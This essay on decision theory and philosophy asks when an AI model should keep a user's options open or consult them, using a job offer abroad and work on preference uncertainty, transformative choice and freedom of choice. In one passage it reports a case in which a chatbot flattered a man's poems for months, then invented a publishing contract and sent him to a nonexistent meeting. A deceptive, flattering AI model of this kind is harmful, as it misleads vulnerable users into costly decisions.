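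A person can value keeping options open even when they are certain of their tastes. Barberà and Grodal, in *Preference for Flexibility and the Opportunities of Choice*, consider someone whose tastes are fixed but who doesn't know which options will still be available when they make the final choice. A user might be sure that moving is worth +8 and still want to keep the lease on their flat, because the employer could withdraw the job offer. Barberà and Grodal prove that uncertainty about availability can explain any complete ranking of menus in which a larger menu always ranks above the smaller ones it contains. They also prove that, without further assumptions about which options will remain available, we can't infer anything about the person's tastes from the ranking.

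A liking for variety could produce the same pattern. Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, cites work by Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe showing that ranking menus by flexibility is mathematically equivalent to ranking them by diversity. A menu's diversity is the sum of the values of the attributes it makes available, such as fast, cheap or comfortable travel. The same ranking could therefore describe people who value having the choice for its own sake. An assistant that sees its user pay to keep an offer open can't conclude from this that the user expects to learn anything.

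Even if uncertainty about tastes is the right explanation, a ranking of menus doesn't separate how likely a taste is from how much would be at stake under it. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, shows that this problem affects both Kreps's model and that of Dekel and colleagues. Each possible taste adds its probability times its value to the sum, and only that product matters. A half chance of +8 and a half chance of −4 contribute 4 and −2, as do a one-in-five chance of +20 and a four-in-five chance of −2.5. Two users with these beliefs would rank every menu the same way, but the first sees a half chance of accepting the job and the second only a one-in-five chance. The difference matters to an assistant deciding whether to start looking for someone to take over the lease.

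Sadowski recovers the probabilities by using an event that everyone can observe. In the main example, a retailer doesn't know future demand but can sign contracts that depend on a public index of consumer confidence.

For the job offer, the event could be whether the user's sister moves to the same city, with a known probability of one half. Suppose the user values an improvement in the terms of moving as much if the sister goes as they value an improvement three times the size if she doesn't. If the value of an improvement is proportional to its size, and the sister's move affects only the probability that the user would love living abroad, the user must think that probability is three times as high if she goes. If improvements in the terms of staying show the reverse ratio, the probability must be 75% if she goes and 25% if she doesn't. The method works only if the public event shifts the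 user's beliefs enough that its outcomes produce at least as many independent patterns of belief as there are relevant tastes.

### A probability distribution over one's own tastes

Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot took a more direct approach in 1975. In their theory of adaptive utility, people have beliefs about their own preferences and revise those beliefs as evidence comes in.

Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, sets it out formally. A parameter θ, the "state of mind", represents the person's true preferences. They don't know θ, but they have a probability distribution over it, and the adaptive utility of a decision d is its average over that distribution:

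ₐu(d) = E[ u(d | θ) ]

The person updates their probability distribution over their own possible preferences by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. The true preferences don't change, and the person can't choose them. "I don't know what I want" then means exactly that the person has a settled preference but assigns probability to several possibilities for what it is.

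For the user who has never lived abroad, θ has two possible values, and the adaptive utility of moving is 2. Suppose that during the month they can talk at length with a friend of similar temperament who made the same move last year. If the user would love living abroad, there is an 80% chance that the friend loved it, and if not, a 20% chance. Hearing that the friend loved it raises the user's probability of loving it from 50% to 80%, which makes moving worth 5.6. Hearing that the friend didn't lowers it to 20%, which makes moving worth −1.6, so the user declines. The two outcomes are equally likely, so waiting the month is worth 2.8 on average, or 1.8 after the holding cost of 1. The user should accept straight away, because that is worth 2.

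Waiting a month for the friend's experience would be justified only if that experience correctly predicted the user's taste more than five times in six. The threshold is the same as for a user who takes a month to answer and sometimes errs, because evidence about the user's taste has replaced the user's own answer.

Houlding points out that adaptive utility makes no difference to an isolated decision, because the person can treat their average preferences as their actual ones. It matters when another decision will follow, because the best first choice may then be one that looks worse on current beliefs but teaches the person more about their preferences. Cyert and DeGroot's *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (1987) describes this kind of exploration as an investment that yields information.

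One problem with the theory is that averaging +8 and −4 assumes a single scale for two possible versions of the same person, one who would love living abroad and one who would miss home. If each version's preferred option counted as 1 and the other as 0, moving and staying would both average ½, and the user would have no reason to favour either. According to Houlding, Craig Boutilier dealt with this by assuming that the best and worst outcomes are the same under every possible set of preferences. That assumption doesn't hold for the job offer, where the best outcome for one version is the worst for the other.

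Houlding avoids that assumption by defining a common scale through hypothetical gambles in which a person's tastes are part of the prize, such as a chance of moving abroad *as someone who loves it*. People may be able to imagine such a gamble, but nobody has ever faced one. The +8 and −4 are therefore harder to justify than they look when the uncertainty is about the user's own tastes.

### Russell and the durian

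Some of this view appears in the assistance-game literature. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* repeats three principles from the book *Human Compatible* (2019). A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should start out uncertain about what they are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. Russell adds that people can't necessarily articulate their values and needs. That claim alone is compatible with the off-switch game, where users only have to recognise what they want.

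*Human Compatible* goes further with the example of durian, a fruit that some people adore and others compare to sewage. Russell had never tried it and did not know which group he would join. He treats this as real uncertainty about a matter of fact. Eating some durian would settle it, and comparing his DNA with that of durian lovers and haters might help, but thinking harder would not settle it. Russell distinguishes this from the uncertainty of a Go player who can't say which of two positions they prefer because they can't calculate far enough ahead. He observes that many people are in the durian situation when they consider a future career or partner.

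This concession is important because the standard assistance game begins with the user observing θ. Someone who has never eaten durian can't observe their taste for it, and has never done anything that would directly reveal it. Introspection may not help much either. *Preferences are confusing*, a forum post that also uses durian, argues that for a truly unfamiliar food, it is hard to make a much better prediction than the share of foods one has liked in the past. The assistive bandit, which came from the same research programme as the assistance game, was an early attempt to model such a person.

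### Is this just uncertainty about the world?

A sceptic could say that the user knows what they want, which is to enjoy their life, and is only unsure how much they would enjoy it in another country. Similarly, someone who hasn't tried durian knows that they like pleasant flavours but doesn't know how durian will taste to them. On this view, the supposed uncertainty about preferences is ordinary uncertainty about the world, even though the unknown fact is inside somebody's head.

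This is right as far as the calculation goes. Adding "would love living abroad" to the list of unknown facts changes none of the values in the example.

Other writers still separate uncertainty about one's own tastes from uncertainty about the world. Houlding distinguishes the state of mind from the state of nature, which determines what a decision leads to, such as which horse wins a race. In *Preference Discovery* (2018), Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig distinguish learning about objective circumstances from learning about one's own tastes. One of the three, for example, had never eaten celeriac and could have missed out on it for life because of a mistaken first impression.

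In real data, it is hard to separate people's uncertainty about their own tastes from their uncertainty about the products. Houlding describes a study by Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane of 3,000 American households that bought laundry detergent over three years. A model in which shoppers considered what they would learn from trying a brand fitted the purchases slightly better than one in which they bought whatever currently seemed best. But the shoppers in the model are uncertain about the brands, for example about how well each one removes stains, so the real shoppers may have learned only about detergent.

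The label does affect what an assistant should do during the month. The assistant can look up rents, working hours and school places on its own, but it can't look up how badly this user will miss their family, at least not in the same way. If that is the main unknown, an assistant that spends the month on research may produce an excellent report on the city without changing the odds, and the month will have been a loss of 1 with no gain.

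The label also affects how useful the lesson is for later decisions. Someone who learns they are prone to homesickness can use that knowledge for every later job offer, whereas knowing the rents in one city helps little when the next offer is in another. For a user who expects several offers, learning about their own tastes is therefore worth more than the calculation for this one job suggests.

Whether the user is uncertain about the world or about their own tastes also matters to the theory of assistance. The standard game can stay as it is in the first case, but in the second we have to drop the assumption that the user observes θ.

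Under either label, however, the user's ignorance is not sufficient for quasi-option value. Suppose the assistant could reliably learn today, from a DNA test like the one Russell imagines for durian, that the user would love living abroad. The user would still be unsure, but given the payoffs in the example, the assistant could accept at once, and waiting a month for the user to find out would gain nothing.

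## The view that unformed values leave nothing yet to learn

A DNA test can detect a taste only if the person already has it. If the user's values are unsettled, the user may have no preference about moving abroad, in which case there is nothing for a test to detect and nothing that the user or the assistant fails to know.

Unformed values are a problem for both of the earlier views, which attribute the value of waiting to a hidden fact about the user. We can still assign a value of 3 to holding the offer and 2 to accepting it. But the 3 now depends on an opinion the user will form during the month. In the formula, that opinion counts as information to be learned, although there seems to be nothing yet to learn.

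The philosophers L. A. Paul, Edna Ullmann-Margalit, Agnes Callard and Ruth Chang have described what it is like to choose in roughly this position. They disagree about what is missing, so their accounts have different implications for whether the assistant should hold the offer.

### Experiences nobody can value in advance

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and love it, but they say you can't know what it's like until you are one. Paul thinks many real decisions, such as having a first child, have the same structure. These experiences are *epistemically* transformative, because you can only learn what they are like by having them, and *personally* transformative, because they change what you care about.

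Paul also uses the example of durian, but draws a different lesson from it than Russell does. In a talk about the book, Paul says that for someone who has never eaten durian, the value of tasting it is in a sense undefined, not just unknown. That person can't choose between durian and pineapple for breakfast by asking which taste they prefer.

If that's right, the +8 and −4 don't belong in the example when the user has never lived abroad, and a month at home wouldn't supply them. The user could talk to people who had moved, but Paul thinks testimony is of limited help, and the vampires' enthusiasm reflects the preferences of vampires. Paul advises choosing according to whether you want to discover who you will become. The user can accept or decline today on that basis. Unless that wish is likely to change, keeping the offer open only reduces their payoff by 1.

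The most direct objection is that people can put a rough value on experiences they haven't had. Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, discusses Mike May, who had an operation that partially restored his sight after 43 years of blindness. Even if May couldn't know what seeing would be like, he could know that it would make him less dependent on other people. Chang adds that most new experiences use familiar capacities, and that we can ask people who resemble us. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) likewise defends the use of probabilities, on the grounds that a new experience often resembles familiar ones enough for us to judge how desirable it is likely to be. Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative decisions*, question whether people decide the way Paul supposes. In their data, what an outcome would feel like often played only a minor role.

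These replies seem right. Someone who has lived away from home at university knows something about homesickness, and anyone can compare salaries. But the replies mainly answer the epistemic half of Paul's problem. A taste for durian might be completely settled before the first bite and just be hard to discover. Unsettled values belong to the personal half, where living abroad changes the standards the user judges it by.

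### Choosing as one person and living as another

Ullmann-Margalit worked on that half of the problem before Paul. *Big Decisions* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2006) suggests that decision theory is suited to middle-sized decisions, much as classical physics holds for middle-sized objects but not for the very small or the very large.

Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting*, an earlier version of the essay published in a 1984/85 yearbook, describes a person as *opting* when they make a choice that will transform their core beliefs and desires and that they can't take back, and they recognise both facts. The rejected life also stays with them as a standard against which they may judge the one they chose. One suggested example is Edward VIII giving up the throne for the woman he loved.

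We call an action rational if it serves the person's desires, given their beliefs. Opting is hard to assess this way because it replaces those beliefs and desires, which Ullmann-Margalit calls the person's "rationality base". Before moving, the user can judge the move only by their current values. They know that other values may replace these, but can't know which ones.

A footnote in *Big Decisions* describes a man who hesitated to have children because he feared becoming boring, like his friends who were parents. Eventually he had a child, did become boring, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit asks how we could judge whether he chose correctly, and on whose behalf we would be answering. If the job offer is like this, +8 might be the rating given by the person who moved and −4 the rating given by the person who stayed, and neither would be a fact about the person deciding today.

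This also makes the move harder to reverse than it looks. A user who kept their lease could resign after a month and go home, but that wouldn't restore their old values. For Ullmann-Margalit, reversing a decision of this kind may not even make sense, since the person who would go back is no longer the person who left.

Even so, Ullmann-Margalit sees a use for keeping options open, and gives an example close to the job offer. A person offered an academic chair in a country they have never visited might first negotiate a term's teaching there, then a year with their family, before making the final decision. By then, it probably won't feel like opting at all. Ullmann-Margalit considers this a reasonable strategy where it is available. Spending a month at home waiting for an answer is different, because it postpones the decision without making it any smaller.

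Small steps have their own danger, which Ullmann-Margalit calls *drifting*. A drifter knows they are making decisions but doesn't realise that any of them is big, and sees only afterwards that together they determined the shape of their life. An assistant could easily cause this while trying to help. It might book a cancellable fortnight abroad, then a three-month rental, then find a tenant for the flat at home, without the user ever deciding to emigrate. A cautious person may take the same steps as a drifter but knows where they lead, so an assistant that breaks a big decision into small ones should tell the user it is doing so.

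### Working toward a value

Callard thinks Paul and Ullmann-Margalit are wrong to concentrate on the moment of decision. Thomason explains in a review of *Aspiration* that Callard sees this dramatic moment as one part of a longer process. Aspiration is the work of coming to care about something that one so far values only dimly. Suppose the user admires people who are at home in two cultures and wants to be like them, but can't yet say what is so good about it. Callard thinks they can act rationally on this partial understanding, even knowing that it is not quite right. She calls such reasons "proleptic", meaning that a person understands them in part now and will fully understand them only after becoming the person they are trying to be.

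*The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) addresses a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from the values I already have, I have created nothing new. If it doesn't, then acquiring it is something that happened to me rather than something I did. Callard responds by reversing the usual order of authority, so that the later self sets the standard and the earlier self tries to understand it and live up to it. The earlier self's desires and ideas can cause the whole change, so the future doesn't have to cause the past, but whether they are on the right track depends on a self that doesn't exist yet.

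Callard argues that people can't acquire values simply by reflecting on them. Someone might examine everything they care about and conclude that, to be consistent, they ought to value independence more, yet still not do so. Similarly, an assistant that spends the month asking the user thoughtful questions about what matters to them may change only what the user thinks they ought to value.

The month could still be useful if the user works at it, say by taking language lessons or spending time with people from the country, because keeping the offer open then gives a value time to form. A user who just waits for a feeling to arrive has little reason to expect one. A month is also a short time for the kind of change Callard describes, and an assistant that kept interrupting the lessons with attractive jobs nearer home might make that change less likely.

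Callard thinks there is still something to learn here, and she describes acting on proleptic reasons as a form of value-learning. But this learning consists of getting better at valuing something, and nobody can hand over the result as they could a test result.

### When neither option is better

Some people know both options well and still can't rank them, for reasons that have nothing to do with how they might change. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) argues that such difficulty need not be due to ignorance.

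Chang argues that two options can be *on a par*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. If they were equally good, any real improvement to the pie should make it better than the sorbet. But you may add whipped cream, agree that the pie has improved, and still not prefer it to the sorbet. Chang says the desserts are similar in value but differ so much in kind that a small improvement to one doesn't make it better than the other.

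The same test works for the job. If the employer adds a little to the salary and the user still can't say that moving is better than staying, the two weren't equal before the raise. The figures of +8 and −4 would then need a different reading. They could be the ends of a range in which no single figure is correct, rather than two possible truths, each with a probability of 1/2. Holding the offer for a month would lower both ends by 1, to −5 and +7, and the user would learn nothing in that time to narrow the range.

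In this situation, Chang thinks, people can create a new reason. Someone torn between philosophy and law can commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy. That commitment makes the excitement a stronger reason for them than it was, and philosophy may then be what they have most reason to choose. It wouldn't be irrational to drift into law because it pleases their parents, but they wouldn't have made the choice their own in the same way.

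In Chang's view, people can commit to one option without closing off the others, because a commitment in her sense can end the next moment if they can no longer stand behind it. An open offer is therefore irrelevant to the commitment itself, but it does harm if the user spends the month waiting for decisive information that doesn't exist.

Chang's account gives the assistant a different reason to consult the user from the one in the off-switch game, where better evidence could replace the user's verdict. If the user's commitment *creates* the reason to choose an option, no prediction can replace that commitment, because until the user commits there is nothing for the prediction to be right about. This is a reason to ask the user today, but it doesn't show that a month's delay is worthwhile.

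A sceptic could reply that the user is just unsure how good each option is, and that a small raise isn't enough to overcome that uncertainty. Chang's answer is strongest for desserts, where you have both in front of you and your own judgement more or less settles which tastes better. It is weaker for a life abroad that the user has never tried. Chang argues that people can be certain enough for practical purposes that neither of two careers is better, but a user who has never left home often won't know enough about living abroad to say that.

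### Preferences that form when somebody asks

The philosophers mostly discuss rare, major choices, but psychologists have found signs that people make up some of their preferences on the spot, even about small things.

In a 2003 experiment, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 MBA students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students first said whether they would buy each one for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet almost everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball. In another of their experiments, people said how much they would have to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered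 hearing it for 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups asked for more money to hear longer noises.

Ariely and colleagues called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness". The starting point is arbitrary, but later answers are consistent with it and with each other. This is a problem for an assistant that infers preferences from behaviour, because consistent answers are usually a sign of a real preference. If the assistant asks whether the user would move for an extra $10,000, that figure might influence every later answer about money, and the answers would still look consistent.

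Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis tried to repeat these results with ordinary goods in 2012 and found only weak effects. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a smaller difference that was not statistically significant. The size of the original effect is therefore a poor guide to how easily people's valuations change.

The evidence for *preference reversals* is stronger. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with similar average payoffs, one with a high chance of a modest win and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants did this every time they chose the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, and economists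 who tried to explain the effect away in the late 1970s reproduced it instead. People probably focus more on the amount of money at stake when naming a price and more on the chance of winning when choosing. It isn't obvious that either answer is the person's real preference. An assistant that asks "Do you want to go?" might similarly get a different answer from one that asks "How much would they have to pay you?"

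Choosing may also change what people like. In 1956, Jack Brehm asked women to rate household goods, let them choose between two of them, and then asked for new ratings. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen item and fall for the rejected one. For decades, psychologists took this as evidence that choices alter preferences, but in 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out a flaw in the design. Ratings are noisy, so someone who gives a toaster and a lamp the same score and then picks the toaster probably liked it slightly more all along, and a second rating may reflect that. Chen and Risen showed that the same pattern can appear even when people give both ratings before they choose.

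Researchers have since designed studies to remove this problem. A 2021 meta-analysis by Hadas Enisman and colleagues covered 43 of them and still found a moderate effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. The usual explanation, that people adjust their attitudes to reduce the discomfort of having given something up, is less well supported. In 2024 many laboratories jointly repeated a related classic experiment, in which people write an essay against their own opinion. Those who felt free to refuse changed their attitudes no more than those who didn't.

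Some evidence suggests that an open option can hold this process back. Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert reported in 2002 that photography students who could still swap the print they had chosen liked it less than students whose choice was final. If emigration works the same way, a user who holds the offer open, or keeps the old flat just in case, might grow less attached to whichever life they choose. But choosing a photograph is very different from emigrating, so the study alone is not a good reason to give up a lease.

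These experiments don't show that people lack settled preferences about their families or careers. In *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, McCoy and Ullman ask whether people facing transformative decisions have any preferences to decide with. The laboratory results make that a fair question, but the answer could easily be different for a decision about a parent than for one about a keyboard. The results do show that an assistant can't assume its question is only uncovering an answer the user already had, which is a greater concern if the same assistant talks to the user every day.

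### What there still is to learn

Hardly anyone starts with no values at all. The 22-year-old may never have weighed a career against home, but they already care about some people more than others, get bored by some kinds of work and feel uneasy in big cities. The students in the 2003 experiment had no firm price in mind for a keyboard, yet nearly all of them ranked it above the trackball. Partly formed values still make some later values much more likely than others. If so, there is still something to learn during the month, which is how the user's values will develop.

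Suppose the user starts learning the language, and whether they keep it up predicts the view they will eventually form with 90% accuracy in either direction. Keeping it up raises the probability of the +8 view from 50% to 90%, which makes moving worth 6.8 on average. Giving it up lowers the probability to 10%, which makes moving worth −2.8, so the user declines. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the month is worth 3.4 on average, or 2.4 after the loss of 1, which is better than accepting immediately. If the prediction were only 80% accurate, it would be no more useful than the friend's experience.

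So even when the user's values are unsettled, the formula can refer to a fact about how those values will develop, rather than about what the user wants. How much anyone can learn about that development depends on the kind of change. Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes two kinds. In the first, a new experience alters a few of a person's beliefs, and the rest adjust in a way that one could in principle calculate from the old ones. The second, opting, is supposed to be more like the sudden switch when a drawing of a vase turns into two faces. The person starts to notice different things and to count different things as evidence, and their old values are little help in predicting the new ones.

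Moving abroad is surely more like the first for some people and more like the second for others. But even a sudden switch might be predictable from outside. *Big Decisions* points out that marrying is rare in any one life but common across a population, and the same is true of emigrating. An assistant with good records of how thousands of people changed after moving might forecast a user's future values better than the user could.

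That makes the arithmetic work, but the calculation then counts the +8 view in favour of moving because the user will come to hold it. Even if that forecast is excellent, it isn't obvious that the user should defer to the view now. Richard Pettigrew's work on choosing for changing selves and a theorem about refining one's own values both bear on this question.

### When a forecast looks like an answer

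Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI advice tends to hide the question altogether. Borrowing Ullmann-Margalit's term, Ji describes an "illusion of opting", in which a person seems to be making a meaningful choice about their life while losing the ability to make one. A score or a ranking can "recast radical uncertainty as ordinary uncertainty". The user sees a probability of success and assumes that somebody has worked out how good the future would be for them, although some of the values that would make it good or bad haven't formed yet.

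One of Ji's examples is a student who chooses computer science because AI has made the subject look valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs the degree was meant to lead to. Another is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry in his spare time. A chatbot praised his poems for months, then invented a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and sent him to a meeting that never took place. The second case fits the argument less well, because the guard's main problem was that the chatbot told him things that weren't true, which an honest one could have corrected.

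Ji makes a philosophical argument and doesn't measure how often AI advice has this effect. Ji also changes Ullmann-Margalit's categories by describing conversion as coercion. Ullmann-Margalit's convert typically has a strong inner sense that there is no other way, but nobody need be forcing them. A user who accepts the top item on a ranked list probably doesn't feel this, so drifting, which Ji also discusses, describes that user better.

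Ji's proposed remedies include telling people what a system can't know and which values its recommendation assumes. Ji also wants designers to keep alternatives visible before anyone makes an irreversible commitment, and institutions to help people return to paths that earlier advice led them to abandon. Ji argues that the stakes are higher for people with few other advisers and little room for error, because they are more likely to treat a single recommendation as a plan for their whole future.

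The first of these remedies is easy to apply to the job offer. Suppose the assistant finds that four in five people with a similar background were glad they had moved. The user would want to know that. But some of those people were judging by values they acquired abroad, so the figure does not mean there is an 80% chance that moving is right for this user.

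## The view that options matter without either uncertainty

Suppose a forecast of the user's values is right, and the user and the assistant both know that moving is worth +8 and that the user will never think otherwise. Waiting would then have no quasi-option value, and the assistant should accept without consulting the user.

Some economists and philosophers think that having a choice is valuable even when nobody is unsure, so a user who loses options still loses something. On their view, quasi-option value explains at most part of why options matter.

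### What choosing adds

In *Freedom of Choice* (1987), Sen distinguishes two ways of valuing a choice. It has instrumental value if it helps a person get something else they want, and intrinsic value if it is worth having for its own sake. Economists have mostly considered the instrumental kind. In standard consumer theory, shoppers are no worse off if a shop removes everything they weren't going to buy.

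Sen's best counterexample is fasting. A person who fasts and a person who has no food both go hungry, but only the one who fasts could have eaten. If the food disappears, the person who was fasting is now merely starving, although they eat as much as before. Sen writes x/S for doing x when the available options are S. Shrinking S to a set T that still contains x turns x/S into x/T, which may be worse.

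A user who is asked about the job and says yes has chosen to move when they could have stayed, but a user whose assistant accepts without asking hasn't made that choice. Living abroad is worth 8 either way, so if choosing is worth a further v, asking is worth 8 + v.

In the off-switch game, better evidence could replace the user's answer but not v, because v doesn't depend on what the assistant learns from that answer.

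But a user who knows their own mind can choose today, so this is a good reason to ask them, but not to wait. Holding the offer for the month would make sense only if the user valued having it open, in itself, at more than 1.

### Options for people who keep changing their minds

The fasting person in Sen's example has a clear preference, but Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, is interested in people who don't. In experiments, people given the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes choose differently about a quarter of the time. Sugden thinks there may often be no true preference behind these choices, and looks for a way to value options that doesn't need one.

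In one example, Sugden buys a sweet drink from a display cabinet on a hot day, though he usually dislikes sweet drinks. The same drink on a lower shelf would not have tempted him. His preference is arbitrary, but he still values being able to act on it, and he would endorse that judgement on reflection even if he would not endorse the preference.

In a harder case, Joe's attitude to risk depends on a mood he can't predict. He can buy a lottery ticket for £11 and later sell it back for £9. Unhappy Joe wants the ticket and happy Joe wants to get rid of it, so he may buy it, sell it back and end up £2 poorer with no ticket. Economists often model such a person as two selves. Unhappy Joe would then want a ban on selling, happy Joe would want a ban on buying, and leaving both options open would not be best under any weighted average of their welfare. Sugden still favours leaving both open, because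 Joe is one continuing person who bought when he wanted to buy and later sold when he wanted to sell.

Sugden compares menus by dominance. Menu A weakly dominates menu B if, for every option on B, A has an option that is at least as good under every preference the person might have. The rule uses no probabilities and, unlike Kreps's formula, doesn't add up values across different tastes.

Suppose the user would value moving at +8 in some weeks and −4 in others. If holding the offer cost nothing, a menu of moving and staying would dominate moving alone. But holding costs 1, so the rule can't rank it against accepting, because accepting is better in an adventurous week (8 against 7) and worse in a homesick one (−4 against −1). The rule does favour letting the user choose today between accepting, declining and paying to hold the offer, because that menu dominates anything the assistant could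 pick on the user's behalf.

Sugden allows for exceptions. For example, people who enjoy a drink might support laws that stop them making decisions with serious long-term consequences while drunk. This is uncomfortably close to the job offer, because a user might also want to be stopped from deciding to emigrate during a week when they feel adventurous.

### Wanting to steer one's later preferences

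Schubert (2015), in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, thinks such cases are common. Schubert objects that Sugden's standard assumes people will reject any constraint on themselves if they are unsure what they will later want. Many people want to guide how their preferences develop. A user who is trying to become more adventurous, for instance, might tell the assistant to accept the job today and ignore any second thoughts. Schubert would ask whether an arrangement lets people try out and learn new preferences, rather than whether it lets them satisfy the ones they already have.

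In his reply, also titled *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden denies that people must approve of whatever they will later want. They only delegate later decisions to their later selves, who are free to deliberate and may by then have spent years cultivating better tastes. He also doubts that most people put learning new preferences first. For the weekly shopping, they would rather have a well-stocked supermarket than a shop full of things they have never tried. He concedes that some people want outside constraints, for example against addictive products, and that the standard may need amending for them.

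The supermarket example is a good answer to Schubert's alternative standard, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Sugden defends the opportunity standard as a guide to public policy, where it matters how common a wish for constraint is. An assistant serves one user, who can say whether they want to be constrained. If the user asks on Monday to be constrained and has second thoughts on Friday, the assistant must either abandon Sugden's standard by enforcing Monday's instruction or make that instruction worthless by giving in. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden still maintains that his approach puts opportunity before welfare.

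### An argument that choice is never good in itself

Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, accepts that options are useful but denies that having a choice is ever good for its own sake. If it were, Gustafsson argues, five conditions should hold:

- **Value of Rational Diversity:** if a rational person could prefer x to y or y to x, a menu of both offers better freedom of choice than x alone.
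- **Insignificance of Dominated Options:** adding options doesn't improve freedom of choice if every rational person must prefer something already on the menu to all of them.
- **Harmlessness of Expansions:** adding options never makes freedom of choice worse.
- **Parity of No-Choice Situations:** no menu with a single option offers better freedom of choice than another such menu.
- **Transitivity:** if one menu's freedom of choice is at least as good as a second's, and the second's is at least as good as a third's, the first's is at least as good as the third's.

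Rational people can disagree about whether to buy insurance or go without it, but everyone should prefer getting it free to either option.

Suppose a person's only option is free insurance. Adding two worse options, buying insurance and going without, neither increases nor reduces their freedom of choice, so the full menu offers exactly as much freedom as free insurance alone. The full menu also offers at least as much freedom as a choice between buying and going without, which offers more than having to buy. Being forced to take free insurance therefore offers more freedom of choice than being forced to buy it. But neither situation offers any choice, so the conditions contradict each other.

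Gustafsson gives up the Value of Rational Diversity, the only one of the five that requires some menu to offer better freedom of choice than another. Without it, we need not suppose that choice has intrinsic value. This would not affect any quasi-option value the job offer has, because that value is instrumental.

A defender of the view can also reject the Insignificance of Dominated Options, as Thomas Hurka does. He argues that turning down nine worse options is itself an exercise of agency. Gustafsson replies with the example of an employee who gains the right to choose any salary lower than the present one, and it is hard to see what is good about gaining that right.

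Sen seems to reject the Parity of No-Choice Situations. Someone ordered to read *Cymbeline*, which they would have chosen anyway, is less unfree than someone ordered to read a book they would never have picked. Gustafsson thinks this example concerns the freedom to lead the life one would choose, not freedom of choice. Sugden's dominance rule would also violate Parity if we used it to measure freedom of choice, because it ranks having only free insurance available above having only bought insurance available, but it satisfies the other four conditions.

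Which condition to give up depends on what the defender values. If they value the range of preferences a menu can satisfy, Parity is the easiest to drop, since one option can satisfy more people than another. If they value the act of choosing, as in the fasting example, Parity is hard to deny and Hurka's answer is the natural one. Peter Jones and Sugden, who proved a similar theorem in 1982, blamed the contradiction on confusing these two kinds of value. Gustafsson replies that the contradiction returns when we consider the two combined.

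For the user who knows that moving is worth +8, staying is a dominated option if choosing it would be irrational. Keeping it available then improves their freedom of choice only if Hurka is right.

### Do people value options they would never use?

In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries something close to Hurka's question. Participants compared the health insurance plans of two otherwise identical men, Mr Green and Mr Yellow, who each needed a minor operation. Each plan covered between one and three hospitals, with ratings for staff and comfort. For each of 15 pairs of plans, participants said who had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best and whose plan was better overall.

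The researchers counted participants as valuing freedom intrinsically if they preferred the plan they thought offered more freedom, even though the other plan's best hospital was at least as good. On average, participants faced about seven pairs where this was possible, and they preferred the freer plan in 48% of them. Among participants who had at least one such pair, 85% preferred the freer plan at least once and 46% at least four times. Among those who had a pair in which the freer plan's best hospital was worse, 34% still preferred the freer plan at least once. The pattern was similar in all ten countries.

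A preference for flexibility could explain why people like an extra hospital that somebody might want. It doesn't explain the responses to a third hospital rated 20% for staff and 30% for comfort, when the two already on the plan scored about 70% and 90%. 55% of participants said adding it gave the patient more freedom, but overall only 25% thought it made the plan better, while 28% preferred the plan without it and the rest saw no difference.

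Many people therefore seem to reject the Insignificance of Dominated Options, at least some of the time. That doesn't show they are right, and the standard behind the 85% figure was easy to meet. Participants had nothing at stake, and they judged the plans immediately after answering a question about freedom. In a 2020 laboratory experiment by Fabrice Le Lec and Benoît Tarroux, two of the same researchers, people valued a menu less than its best option, perhaps because they were afraid of choosing badly. Ferreira and colleagues leave open whether people would pay for options they don't expect to use, so we can't tell from their results whether v exceeds the month's cost of 1.

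### Assistants that maximise what the user can do

Some AI researchers have built assistants that try to increase the user's options without working out what the user wants. Turner and colleagues' POWER measures what the assistant can achieve, whereas these assistants maximise a measure of what the *user* can bring about. The usual measure is *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005:

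𝔈 = max over p(a) of I(a; s′)

Here a is the user's action, s′ is the resulting state of the world, and p(a) is the probability that the user takes each action. I is mutual information, which measures how much one could infer about the action from the result. If each of k actions reliably leads to a different result, empowerment is log₂ k bits. A user who can still accept or decline the job has 1 bit, and a user whose assistant has already accepted has 0 bits. The calculation doesn't use the +8 and −4.

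Yuqing Du, Anca Dragan and colleagues proposed empowerment as an objective for assistants in *AvE* (2020). Vivek Myers and colleagues extended it to more complex settings, including a cooperative cooking game, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). Both papers mainly present empowerment as a substitute for inferring the user's goals, which is hard when there are many possible goals. Empowerment is therefore a response to the assistant's uncertainty about those goals, even though the assistant never tries to resolve that uncertainty.

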